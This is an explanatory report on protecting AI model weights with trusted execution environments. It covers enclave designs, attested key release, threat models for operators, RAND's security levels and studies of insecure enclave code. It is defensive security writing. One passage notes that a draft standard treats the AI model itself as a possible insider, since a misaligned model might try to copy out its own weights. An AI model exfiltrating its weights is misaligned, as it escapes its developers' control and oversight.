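# Security flaws in trusted execution environment software and the protection of AI model weights

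## How an enclave protects model weights

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The operating system and its administrators should be unable to read or change the memory inside. An enclave is the program or virtual machine that runs in such an area. Phones and cloud servers have had TEEs for years, mostly to guard payment details and cryptographic keys. AI developers now also use them to run a model on someone else's computer without giving the owner a copy of the model.

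The weights are the part of a language model worth copying. The model computes its answers through a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly matrix multiplications, and the weights are the numbers that training has set for those operations. Anyone who has the weights and knows the order of the operations (the architecture) can run the model without its developer's permission or limits on use. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, or parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

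Suppose a developer owns a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, so the weights fill 2 terabytes (TB). The developer wants to serve the model from another company's machine, which is full of GPUs, the processors that do most AI arithmetic. The hosting company's staff control the machine's operating system, disks and network, and physical access to the server room.

The usual reason to accept such an arrangement is to keep the customer's data on site. NVIDIA's reference architecture for running proprietary models on customer-controlled machines, last updated in June 2026, sets out the alternatives in its *Introduction*. The developer can serve the model from its own cloud, which protects the weights but requires the customer to send its data off site, or it can provide open weights, which keeps the data on site but gives up the secrecy of the weights.

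### Why encryption alone falls short

Ordinary encryption protects the 2 TB of weights on a disk and on a network cable, but not while the model runs, because the processor has to multiply the actual numbers. The hosting company's machine must therefore hold the unencrypted weights in memory, where an administrator of a normal server could read them. Security engineers call weights in this state "data in use", as opposed to data at rest or in transit. Confidential computing is the industry's term for protecting data in use.

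Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, is still far too slow to replace enclave hardware for large models. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs to process a prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments) with a model of 8 billion parameters, before producing the first word of the answer. Memory is as serious a problem. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) put the requirement for a model of that size at 112 TB, about 7,000 times the size of its weights at 2 bytes each, though the paper's compression method cut this more than a hundredfold.

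These systems also protect the user's query, whereas a developer worried about theft needs to protect the weights. In the set-up that Jayashankar and colleagues assume, the user encrypts the query and the server holds the weights in plaintext. Encrypting the weights too would make the arithmetic even slower.

A TEE slows inference much less than homomorphic encryption does. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured throughput losses of 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs in confidential mode and under 10% in Intel's processor TEEs. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the slowdown could well be different for a 2 TB model spread over many GPUs, though hardly by the factor of thousands that would make homomorphic encryption competitive.

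According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an enclave gives the developer memory that even the operating system's kernel cannot read, a processor that disables breakpoints and other debugging features inside the enclave, and a signed proof of which code is running there. The proof matters as much as the isolation, because without it the developer could not distinguish a real enclave from an ordinary program imitating one and would be sending the key to whoever asked for it.

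### Four kinds of enclave

The main practical difference between the kinds of TEE is how much software sits inside the boundary with the secret. All of them must let some data cross that boundary to be useful.

**Intel SGX** (Software Guard Extensions) isolates part of a single process in an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and checks its integrity. The operating system and the rest of the application stay outside the enclave. Intel describes two kinds of calls across the enclave boundary in its SGX developer guide. An ECALL goes from the untrusted application to a function inside the enclave, and an OCALL goes from the enclave out to the application. The developer lists the permitted functions in an interface file, and a tool generates the code that passes arguments across the boundary.

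An SGX enclave cannot use operating-system services directly. To read a file of encrypted weights, it must make an OCALL, and untrusted code outside the enclave supplies the reply. Arguments to an ECALL end up inside the enclave, but if an argument is a pointer, only the address is passed in. The data at that address may remain in outside memory, which the host can alter at any time. An OCALL cannot share enclave memory with the application (Xu, 2019, *Writing a SGX application*), so the enclave must copy out whatever the application needs.

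**ARM TrustZone**, common in phones and small devices, splits the processor and memory into a normal world and a secure world. A client program in the normal world calls a trusted application in the secure world through functions from the development kit, passing small values or references to shared memory. A 2 TB model is too large to run this way, but developers do put small models on devices. In *What You Trust Is Insecure*, Niu, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined 241 open-source projects that use SGX or TrustZone and classed 28 of them, or 12%, as protecting AI models.

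**Confidential virtual machines** put a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, inside the boundary. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). Red Hat's *Configuring RHEL on Public Cloud Platforms with AMD SEV SNP* describes the three stages of AMD's version. SEV encrypted the virtual machine's memory, SEV-ES added encryption of the processor's registers, and SEV-SNP added integrity protection, which prevents the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) from tampering with memory or replaying an old copy of it.

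According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, all of a guest's memory starts out private, and the guest converts particular pages to shared when a device driver has to exchange data with the hypervisor. The guest also makes hypercalls, which are requests to the hypervisor, and receives interrupts from it. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, count all of these interfaces as places where the host can attack. They also treat the firmware, the kernel and the kernel's command line, all of which the host loads, as untrusted until attestation has verified them.

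**AWS Nitro Enclaves** run in isolated memory and processor cores taken from a rented virtual machine. An enclave can communicate only through a predefined tunnel to that virtual machine, where a proxy program forwards traffic to an approved list of services. Amazon's Nitro hardware and hypervisor provide both the isolation and the signed proof, so the developer has to trust the cloud's hypervisor, which SEV-SNP and TDX treat as potentially malicious.

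A confidential virtual machine is the realistic choice for the trillion-parameter model, since GPU software expects a full operating system. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX much easier to work with than SGX. However, TDX requires trust in more code, because it includes the entire guest operating system and its services, whereas SGX with a thin compatibility layer requires trust in that layer and the program. With TDX, the developer must also set up features such as disk encryption that the SGX layer handles automatically.

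### The path of the weights

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the same main stages. The stages for the 2 TB model are as follows.

1. **Encryption by the owner.** The developer encrypts the weights on its own premises and places the key in a key management service (KMS), which holds keys and decides who may use them. It also builds the enclave image: the inference server, the startup code and little else. The image should contain no secrets, because anyone who gets hold of it can take it apart.

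2. **Storage on the host.** The encrypted weights can travel inside the image, sit on attached storage or come over the network after startup, according to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*. The hosting company can copy all 2 TB at this stage, and a patient thief might keep them in the hope of obtaining the key later.

3. **Launch and measurement.** The hosting company starts the enclave, and the platform computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software that it loads. In NVIDIA's design the measurement covers the bootloader, kernel, drivers, inference server and any configuration that affects the release policy, so a change to any of them produces a different value. Whatever the enclave reads without a measurement is an unmeasured input, and weights that arrive after startup are one.

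4. **Attestation.** A verifier sends the enclave a nonce, a value for one use only. The enclave returns a hardware-signed report that contains the measurement and the nonce, along with similar evidence from the GPU. The verifier compares the measurement with the values that the developer approved. The nonce shows that the report is fresh and not a recording of an earlier one.

5. **Key release.** If the report passes, the KMS encrypts the weight key to a temporary public key that the report contains, and sends it back. Only the enclave holds the matching private key, so the host can carry the message but cannot open it. This is attested key release.

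6. **Decryption.** The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. Plain weights now exist on a machine that the developer does not own, for the first time.

7. **Transfer to the GPU.** The weights have to leave the processor for the GPUs, and the connection between them runs through hardware that the host controls. The enclave therefore encrypts them again for the crossing. On NVIDIA's recent GPUs they arrive in a protected region of GPU memory behind hardware firewalls, as Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) explains. No current GPU holds 2 TB, so this happens on several of them.

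8. **Inference.** The server begins to accept requests. The plain weights stay in protected memory for as long as the service runs, which may be months.

The hosting company takes part in nearly all of these stages. It stores the files, launches the enclave and carries its messages. It can also switch the enclave off at any time, which a TEE cannot prevent. But if everything works, the company handles only ciphertext and a program image that was never secret.

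After decryption, the security of the weights depends on the enclave's isolation and on every program inside it handling them safely. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* concludes that any component with access to unencrypted weights must be inside the boundary that attestation covers. Attestation confirms which code is running but does not show that the code is safe. If the approved inference server writes part of its memory to a log on shared storage, attestation will still pass and the weights will leak.

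### Systemic and introduced risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the ways this can fail into systemic and introduced risks. Systemic risks come with the platform and include flaws in the processor's isolation, leaks through caches and other side channels, physical attacks on memory, bugs in GPU firmware, and tampering by or through a vendor. Introduced risks come from the people who build the inference system and would exist even if every purchased component were sound.

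The introduced risks on their list are mostly mundane. A developer leaves a way to run the enclave in debug mode and still obtain the key. A KMS policy has a second rule that allows decryption from outside the enclave, or too many employees can edit the policy. The host, which supplies the enclave's incoming data, exploits a memory error in the code that parses it. Someone compromises the server that builds the image. In the running example, any of these could give the hosting company, or an intruder in its systems, all 2 TB without any attack on the chip.

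NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the hardware does not protect against vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine, logging of sensitive data by the application, or a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. It also excludes side channels and physical attacks.

Against a systemic flaw, most developers can only watch for disclosures, patch quickly and choose their hardware with care. Pattern Labs and Anthropic pass on a recommendation from RAND, a research institute, that owners of the most sensitive models employ a team to look for unknown flaws of this kind. Developers have more control over introduced flaws, which they can find through design review, code audits and attack exercises before the weights reach the machine. Most decisions in building an enclave can either create or prevent an introduced flaw.

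Whether a flaw counts as a systemic risk can depend on who wrote the software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic classify a key management service (KMS) that checks attestation signatures incorrectly as a systemic risk, which is right when the KMS belongs to a cloud provider. But they also describe designs in which the model owner writes its own KMS to avoid depending on that provider, and in those designs the owner introduces the bug.

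## Deciding which operators must be unable to read the weights

A promise to keep weights secret "from the operator" is unclear unless it specifies which operator, because one inference server can easily have half a dozen. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a guide for AI developers, recommends a secure enclave to reduce unauthorized access but doesn't specify whose. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, separates confidential computing into two purposes, keeping the cloud provider away from a customer's code and data and letting customers divide their own workload into more-trusted and less-trusted parts. A system that fully achieves the first purpose can still let the customer's own staff copy all 2 TB of weights.

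The builder therefore needs a threat model, which states who the attackers are, what they can do and which attacks are out of scope. In theirs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls every machine, network and storage bucket outside the enclave, and that each party to the system regards the others as attackers. They adopt a modest aim from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, which is that theft by the platform's owner should not be "an economically or logically viable attack". Whether an attack is economically viable depends partly on the value of what it would steal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, so an attack that would be far too expensive for stealing one company's payment keys could be worthwhile for stealing a frontier model.

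### The candidates

Six kinds of operator could plausibly reach the weights in the running example:

- The model owner's own administrators, who manage its cloud account, storage and deployment tools.
- The host administrators of a cloud or hosting company, who control the hypervisor, disks and network around the enclave.
- Data-centre technicians, who can open the machine, swap its memory modules or attach equipment to its cables. They may work for a different company from the host administrators.
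- A customer that runs the model on its own hardware, and so has administrative and physical access for as long as it likes.
- The KMS administrator, who may never log in to the inference server but decides who receives the key.
- Whoever builds the enclave image, and thereby chooses the code that will handle the plain weights.

The list could also include the supplier of the confidential-computing software, the application developer and the end user, to whom NVIDIA gives separate roles. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, counts the AI model itself as a possible insider, since a misaligned model might try to copy out its own weights. The draft leaves specific defences to a later revision.

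The parties also usually trust each other with some things but not others. For each party, NVIDIA lists what the others trust it to do and what they do not trust it with. The platform operator, for example, must keep the machine running and launch the enclave correctly, but should never see the weights, the keys or the enclave's memory.

### What the vendors' designs exclude

AWS built its Nitro system, the hardware and hypervisor under its rented servers, to keep its own staff out of customer data. According to AWS, no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. An employee repairing a server must use a limited set of logged administrative interfaces, none of which gives access to customer data. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as extending this promise to machines with GPUs and with Amazon's own AI chips, which hold the weights for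 most of the time the weights are in use.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that outsiders cannot easily check a promise of this kind. AWS offers assurance beyond its own documentation in two ways. It has made the limits on operator access a contractual duty by writing them into its service terms, and it commissioned a review by the security firm NCC Group in 2023. AWS (2026) says the review confirmed all its Nitro security claims, but NCC Group described the scope as the design of the administrative interfaces and the processes by which AWS creates and manages them. That scope is right for judging whether a rogue AWS administrator could read a customer's memory, though it is narrower than a search for flaws in the hypervisor or the chips.

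More recently, AWS has turned to mathematical proofs that its isolation software is correct. Even with a perfect proof, developers would still have to trust AWS to build that software. Nitro offers them substantial protection against individual AWS employees, but very little against AWS as a company or an intruder in its development process.

With AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the developer trusts the processor maker instead of the cloud's hypervisor. That trust extends to firmware the developer usually cannot inspect. Physical attacks are the weak point. Cohere, an AI developer that uses both technologies, lists power analysis, electromagnetic analysis and invasive probing of the chip among the remaining risks. Nitro is also exposed to physical attacks, but AWS manages the risk with fences and guards. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes strict control at the perimeter and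 at each building's entrance. It also mentions AWS Outposts, which puts Nitro hardware in the customer's own facilities, where the guards work for the customer.

NVIDIA has published two versions of its reference design for running proprietary models on customer hardware, one for plain virtual machines and one for Kubernetes, a system that schedules software across a cluster of machines. In both, administrators of the host, storage and network should be unable to see the weights by normal means. The Kubernetes version extends this restriction to cluster and node administrators. Neither version covers the threats already described as out of scope, from vulnerable inference code to physical attack, so both depend heavily on the people who write the software and manage the keys. NVIDIA's division of roles gives some protection if a key-release administrator is compromised, because that administrator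 has no administrative access to the host by default.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* states that the boundary in the Kubernetes design does not cover network connections between applications, so each application has to set up its own secure channel. If the inference server runs as two programs in separate enclaves and one sends weights to the other without such a channel, the host's network administrator can read them even though both enclaves are sound.

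Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted is designed to prevent even Cohere from reading users' prompts and responses. Cohere's *Security Model* counts the cloud provider, the cluster software and Cohere itself, including its support staff, among the untrusted parties. The user's device encrypts each request to a key generated by the enclave, and the request stays encrypted until it is inside the enclave. Users must still trust the processor and GPU makers, Intel's attestation service, and the process that builds the enclave image, which Cohere has made reproducible so that others can check it. Cohere does not extend its promise to model weights, so a developer that copied the design to protect them would have to work out a new list of attackers.

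### Why user data and weights need separate threat models

A user who sends medical records to a model may fear that its owner will read or keep them, but the owner is the victim if someone steals the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting user data and protecting weights as independent. A system can offer either or both, but the data takes a different path in each case, so each needs its own design.

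NVIDIA's exclusions illustrate the difference between protecting weights and protecting customer data. One of them is a malicious enclave image supplied by the model provider. Such an image could send every customer prompt to the provider, but it hardly matters for the weights, because a provider has no reason to steal from itself. Similarly, a payload log exposes the user's prompts and the model's answers but does not normally contain weights. A log that includes a dump of the server's memory could contain both.

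A developer can also keep the weights secret from a hosting company that reads every prompt. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the user's encrypted connection ends at the hosting company, which decrypts the request and passes it to the enclave. A customer who hears that such a service "runs in an enclave" could easily assume, wrongly, that the company can't read their prompts.

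Limits on outgoing traffic can also help protect weights, because a thief has to move hundreds of gigabytes to take them unencrypted. The same limits are nearly useless for prompts, which may be only a few kilobytes and can be exposed by almost any leak. They also do little to protect the key that decrypts the weights, since a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes. A hosting company that already stores the encrypted weights needs only that key to read them.

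### RAND's requirements for the most dangerous models

RAND defined five security levels for weights in 2024, each matched to a more capable class of attacker. SL4 and SL5 are for models whose theft could endanger the public. The attackers at these levels range from leading state-sponsored groups to the top-priority operations of the most capable nation-states. RAND includes confidential computing at SL4, "when available", and attaches three conditions:

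1. The TEE must include protection against physical attacks.
2. A key generated inside the TEE, and stored only there, must encrypt the weights.
3. The TEE may run only prespecified, audited and signed code, which may output the model's response but not the weights, the key or anything else.

RAND noted at the time that confidential computing on GPUs failed the first condition. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still described the commercial threat models as excluding physical attacks.

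The usual method of attested key release fails the second condition because the key is held in an outside KMS, where at least one administrator can release it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's condition as effectively requiring a KMS inside the enclave. They warn that this is hard to build, because some enclaves have no permanent storage and the KMS would have to keep its keys in the memory of an enclave that never shuts down. The hosting company can switch that enclave off, which would destroy the keys.

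The second condition also concerns where the weights were before they were encrypted. If the owner trained the model on ordinary servers, an unencrypted copy has existed outside any enclave, within reach of the owner's staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either hardening the training servers and destroying the unencrypted copy once an encrypted one exists, or training the model inside a TEE from the start. Either way, the model owner becomes one of the operators who must be unable to read the weights.

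RAND's other SL4 rules limit even further where a model can run. They bar third parties from ever having access to the weights or the protected machines. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet its storage rules, and it considered any cloud insufficient unless the developer's hardware had at least a separate room. A shared cloud, an outside inference provider and a customer's server room would therefore all fall short of SL4, whatever TEE they used.

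Hardware also limits how much data can leave the protected machines, and RAND suggests a limit of 5% of the size of the weights per year. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would accept weights compressed to 4 bits each, which would shrink the trillion-parameter model to 500 GB. The limit is then 25 GB a year, or about 800 bytes a second. At roughly 4 bytes per token, the model could produce 200 tokens a second, which is enough for a few users at a time but far too few for a large commercial service. RAND reports a heated debate among its experts about whether such limits work at all. They cannot protect the key, because its 32 bytes could leave in 0.04 seconds.

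At SL5, the weights themselves, not just their keys, are kept inside a tamperproof device modelled on the hardware security modules that protect the most sensitive cryptographic keys. The device can run and fine-tune the model but has no function for exporting the weights, and the hardware enforces this restriction. RAND expected developers to use such devices for all production, including at customers' premises. It knew of no existing implementation and judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The alternative to the device was a completely isolated network from which no more than 50 GB of data could leave per month.

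RAND has since extended the framework without replacing these requirements. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renames the original levels as WSL1 to WSL5 and adds a parallel scale for research know-how. It treats the weight levels as the foundation, partly because anyone who obtains the weights may also learn some of the methods behind them.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues develops SL5 in more detail. (Their "Weight Enclave" is an isolated network segment within one building, not an enclave in the sense of a TEE.) It requires the AI accelerator, such as a GPU, to protect itself from the host, with four main features:

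- The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and the host cannot override that control even with full privileges.
- A secure element inside the accelerator stores the keys, out of the host's reach.
- The accelerator checks a signature on all code before running it, down to the individual mathematical operations that make up a workload.
- Accelerators encrypt the data that they exchange with one another.

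NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs do not meet the first of these requirements, according to Thiergart and colleagues, because their memory isolation depends on a TEE in the main processor. Signing code may not be enough either, since a hostile host could run permitted operations in an order that leaks data. The remedies under consideration are firmware that checks the order, or larger blocks of code that developers have verified as a whole.

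This standard covers people in as much detail as chips. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter the protected area unescorted, and they must go in pairs. A technician from an equipment vendor must be escorted at all times. The network has no outside connections, because the standard is written for a laboratory that uses its best models internally for research. A developer could not serve a model to paying customers under these rules, whereas RAND in 2024 still hoped that special hardware would make that possible.

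### The 2 TB model in three settings

Most commercial models do not need SL4, and for them the choice of operators depends mainly on where the model runs.

#### The developer's own cloud account

Suppose the developer rents GPU machines in its own AWS account. Nitro should keep AWS staff out of the machines' memory. But the developer's own administrator can log in to an ordinary virtual machine and copy the weights, and the hardware won't prevent it, because administrator accounts are meant to have that access.

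AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* treats this as a separate job. The developer creates an attestable machine image and configures it as an isolated environment. The KMS can then release the key only to a machine that proves it is running that image. The image should have no remote login. Administrators may still have considerable power from outside the virtual machine, because they can duplicate or reconfigure it and perhaps edit the KMS policy to give themselves the key.

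RAND's rules for SL3 limit how many insiders may have each kind of access to the weights. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface with limited output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Some of RAND's experts wanted the total number with access to be in the low tens, but others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

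If the developer also distrusts the cloud company, it can move to SEV-SNP or TDX, but it should then consider where the key is kept. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a provider essentially has access to a KMS that it runs itself, so a developer that excludes the cloud's hypervisor but leaves the key in the cloud's KMS still trusts the same company with the key. Using the provider's KMS is less of a contradiction with Nitro, because the developer has already decided to trust AWS.

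#### A third-party inference provider

Now suppose an inference provider runs the model on its own fleet and sells access to it. The provider's administrators control the host, and the provider may have commercial reasons to want a copy of the weights. If the provider rents its machines from a larger cloud, there are two sets of host administrators.

If the provider rents from AWS, the provider is AWS's customer, and Nitro's ban on access by AWS staff does not stop the provider's own staff from logging in to the machines they rent. The developer therefore needs an attested image that locks out the provider's staff, and it needs to control the key-release policy itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that the model owner loses its assurance if anyone else controls the KMS and only software policies protect it.

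NVIDIA points out that the infrastructure provider cannot assume that the model developer's software is harmless, because it might contain malicious code or try to break out of its virtual machine. The provider may therefore insist on inspecting or building the software image. If the provider builds it alone, the developer needs to be able to check the result to know that the code does not leak the weights.

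#### The customer's premises

NVIDIA wrote its reference designs for the hardest setting, the customer's server room. The customer's administrators control all the host software there, but TDX or SEV-SNP together with a GPU in confidential mode should prevent them from reading the unencrypted weights. The developer can hold the decryption key in its own KMS and refuse to release it to any machine that fails attestation.

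However, the customer also owns the building. NVIDIA names the enterprise customer and the platform operator as parties that should not see unencrypted weights, but it excludes physical attacks, which these two parties have the best opportunity to carry out. A thief would have to get past the guards at a cloud data centre, but here the customer employs the guards and can take a machine apart undisturbed. An accurate promise would be that the customer's administrators cannot read the weights with the software tools they have, and that the contract forbids the customer to attack the hardware.

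How much protection the contract gives depends on the customer. A bank with a reputation and assets to lose may be a reasonable risk, while a company under the influence of a hostile state probably is not. A court can award damages after a theft but can't recall the copies, and the developer may never learn of the theft. A developer could sensibly decline to deploy its most capable models in this setting and offer customers a smaller model instead.

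### Which control stops which operator

The table lists what each operator could access without special protection and what blocks that access. "Software policy" covers access rules and working procedures that an authorised person can change.

| Operator | Access that comes with the role | Control that should stop it | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner's administrators | Cloud account, storage, login to the server | Attested image without remote login; key released only to that image | Hardware for the attestation, software policy for the key |
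| AWS host administrators (Nitro) | Host server and hypervisor | No login and no interface for reading customer memory | AWS's own hardware and hypervisor, backed by contract |
| Other host administrators (SEV-SNP or TDX) | Host operating system, hypervisor, disks, network | Encrypted and isolated memory; GPU in confidential mode | Hardware |
| Inference provider's staff | The rented machines and usually the serving software | Attested image; KMS under the model owner's control | Hardware and software policy |
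| Data-centre technicians | Memory modules, cables, the open machine | Guards, escorts and inspections; memory encryption stops only simpler attacks | Mostly software policy and contract |
| Customer's administrators, own premises | All host software | Encrypted and isolated memory; KMS under the model owner's control | Hardware and software policy |
| Customer's staff with physical access | The whole machine, without supervision | Licence terms and inspections | Contract |
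| KMS administrator | The rule that decides who receives the key | Approval by two people; no administrative access to the host | Software policy |
| Builder of the enclave image | The code that handles plain weights | Source review and independent comparison of builds | Software policy |
| Chip maker or platform vendor | Firmware and the keys that sign attestations | Outside audits and the vendor's reputation | Contract, where one exists |

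The table assumes that a different person fills each role, which is often untrue in a small company. If one engineer builds the enclave image and also maintains the list of approved measurements in the KMS, that engineer can approve an image that copies the weights to outside storage. The hardware will attest to that image correctly, and the KMS will release the key.

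## Which coding flaws appear in real enclave software

A developer can correctly decide which operators to exclude and still write an enclave that leaks the weights to them. Niu and colleagues presented the broadest count of such mistakes, a review of 241 open-source projects, in March 2026 at SANER, a software engineering conference.

### The GitHub study

Niu and colleagues searched GitHub for TEE terms together with programming terms such as ECALL, and found 1,547 repositories active between January 2011 and May 2025. They removed 1,250 with fewer than 10 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), then 40 tutorials and demos, then 16 without genuine enclave code. Of the remaining 241, 149 use Intel SGX and 92 use ARM TrustZone.

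Scripts located the enclave code in each project by its folder names and function calls. Two authors then read the code independently, looking for departures from the official guidelines and flaws described in earlier research, and a third checked the doubtful cases. The review took about 100 hours, or 25 minutes per project. They found at least one insecure practice in 61 projects (25.3%).

The table shows the count for each flaw and what the hosting company could gain from it in the 2 TB model example. An initialization vector (IV) is a value that must not repeat with the same encryption key.

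| Insecure practice | Projects | Share of the 241 | Possible gain for the hosting company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key or IV fixed in the source code | 25 | 10.4% | The weight key, or weaker encryption of the weights |
| Secrets written to logs | 19 | 7.9% | The weight key, if the log reaches the host |
| Missing input validation | 11 | 4.6% | A way to corrupt the enclave's memory and perhaps control it |
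| No check of the caller's identity or attestation | 6 | 2.5% | Answers to requests that the enclave should refuse |
| File paths or other constants fixed in the code | No count | No count | Depends on what the path or constant controls |

About 68% of the projects run cryptography in the enclave. Nearly half of those (78 projects, or 32.4% of the total) reimplement cryptographic functions instead of calling the ones in the official software development kit (SDK).

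"Reimplement" is a broad label, though. It covers both a hand-written cipher in router firmware and projects that port OpenSSL or mbedTLS, two established libraries, into the enclave. Writing a cipher by hand is usually a mistake, but porting a well-tested library can be sensible, especially as Intel's SGX SDK offers only some of the functions developers want. Official code can have flaws too, and *A Tale of Two Worlds* led to security patches in Intel's SGX SDK, Microsoft's Open Enclave and Google's Asylo. The cryptography in the 78 projects deserves a closer look, but it is not necessarily broken.

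### How far to trust the counts

The four counts add up to exactly 61, the number of flawed projects. Yet Niu and colleagues state that projects often had several flaws, which should make the total higher. They most likely filed each project under its main flaw, though projects whose only flaw was a fixed path could, by coincidence, have exactly offset the overlaps. If each project was filed only under its main flaw, each count is a minimum. A project that both hard-coded its key and printed it to a log would appear in only one row, so the total of 61 is more reliable than the ranking of the flaws.

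Counting projects also hides how many flaws each one has. In *Finding Missing Input Validation in TEEs via LLM-Assisted Symbolic Execution*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, tested a detection tool on 11 real cases of missing validation. Nine came from one GitHub project and two from another. Both projects had fewer than 10 stars in a count the group published later, so the popularity filter would probably have excluded them.

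Niu and colleagues report that their two reviewers agreed almost perfectly on which repositories contained real enclave code (Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is complete agreement), but they give no such figure for the flaws. Experts can agree about flaws once they are shown the right lines, as when two of them labelled 110 code samples for *Automated Repair of TEE Partitioning Issues via DSL-Guided and LLM-Assisted Patching* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) and agreed on 105. It is harder to find the right lines in a large project within 25 minutes.

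The reviewers did not try to exploit the flaws they found. In some of the 61 projects, the only flaw may be a test key that nobody uses. Niu and colleagues accept that some flaws may come from prototyping. They say developers often carry such flaws into production, but they don't say how many of the 61 projects were production systems.

### A different pattern in phones

An older review of TrustZone software found far more validation errors. In *SoK*, Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues (2020) collected 207 bug reports from 2013 to mid-2018, mainly on TEE systems from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro. They classified 187 implementation bugs, of which 121 (65%) were failures to check input or output values properly. Of these 121, 62 were in trusted applications and 52 were in the secure-world kernel. Only 11 of the 187 bugs (6%) were in cryptography or other security mechanisms,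 including a storage key hard-coded in OP-TEE, Linaro's open-source system.

In the GitHub study, by contrast, missing validation accounts for 11 of the 61 flawed projects (18%), and fixed keys and IVs for 25 (41%). Part of the gap comes from the unit of counting, since one badly written kernel can produce dozens of bug reports but would count as a single project. The method of discovery probably matters more. People who attack phones look for memory errors because these can give them control of the device. A reviewer reading source code will quickly notice a hardcoded key or a secret in a print statement, but can easily overlook a missing length check. Ma and colleagues explain in their paper on missing validation that such bugs often appear only with particular inputs and along particular paths through the program.

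The bug reports have their own biases. Qualcomm accounts for 92 of the 124 reports with a public severity score, which Cerdeira and colleagues think may simply reflect more diligent reporting. The reports also cover only flaws that someone had found and disclosed.

The GitHub figure of 4.6% is a poor reason to give input checks a low priority, because large companies make these errors too. In *TeeRex*, Cloosters, Rodler and Davi (2020) found vulnerabilities in SGX enclaves from Intel, Baidu and WolfSSL, and in fingerprint software on popular laptops. Many of the enclaves they analysed had memory errors that would let an attacker redirect the program or write to memory locations of their choice.

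A flaw in one program can also expose others. In one attack that Cerdeira and colleagues describe, an intruder took over Widevine, the trusted application that protects streamed video on Android phones, and used a second flaw to take control of the secure world's kernel. This would have exposed a developer's model in another trusted application on that phone, however careful the developer had been.

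### The gap around large models

Niu and colleagues do not break the flaws down by field, so their paper doesn't show how many of the 28 AI projects were insecure. At the average rate across all fields, about seven would be. Three of the nine projects in the benchmark that Ma and colleagues used for automated repair are AI systems: DarkneTZ, PPFL and a small image classifier called LeNet-5. However, the benchmark mixes sound code with faulty code and adds artificial variants, so it can't be used to estimate how often AI projects are insecure.

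The 28 AI projects also differ greatly from the running example, which has 2 TB of weights. Eleven divide their models among separate enclave modules, nine embed a single small network, and eight use a compiler to fit the model into the enclave. The first version of SGX limited memory to 128 MB, and the example's weights would need roughly 15,000 times as much.

The GitHub study leaves out confidential virtual machines, the realistic choice for a model of that size. Two other papers partly cover them. In *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four systems that run unmodified programs in enclaves. Three use SGX, and the fourth, Confidential Containers, uses SEV-SNP or TDX. The team sent abnormal data across the trust boundary from both sides and reported twelve new bugs and three CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of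 vulnerabilities).

Two of the problems were in Confidential Containers. A network driver did not check a length value from the host, and the software did not verify storage that the host attached. According to Liu and colleagues, a malicious host could use the unverified storage to read an encrypted container image once the enclave had decrypted it. If a developer shipped model weights inside such an image, the host could read them even if the developer had made no coding error, because the flaw is in software the developer adopted.

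In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) studied 115 TEE deployments, including 15 SEV-SNP and three TDX projects. They tested whether an outsider could rebuild the software and obtain the same measurement, and found this impossible for 91% of the deployments. The result matters for attestation but gives little evidence about keys in code or missing checks.

There seems to be no count of application flaws in confidential virtual machines to compare with the 25.3%. Fixed keys and logs that leak data would do the same damage there, since neither depends on the type of TEE. Validation errors probably shift from the application to the guest's kernel and drivers, which handle much of the data that an SGX developer has to check by hand.

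### Why developers make these errors

Niu and colleagues suggest that developers trust the hardware too much. They trace this to a lack of training in TEE security, thin security documentation in the SDKs, and the complexity of enclave development, which lacks mature tools. They "qualitatively argue" for these causes from the code and from internal discussions, and did not interview the developers.

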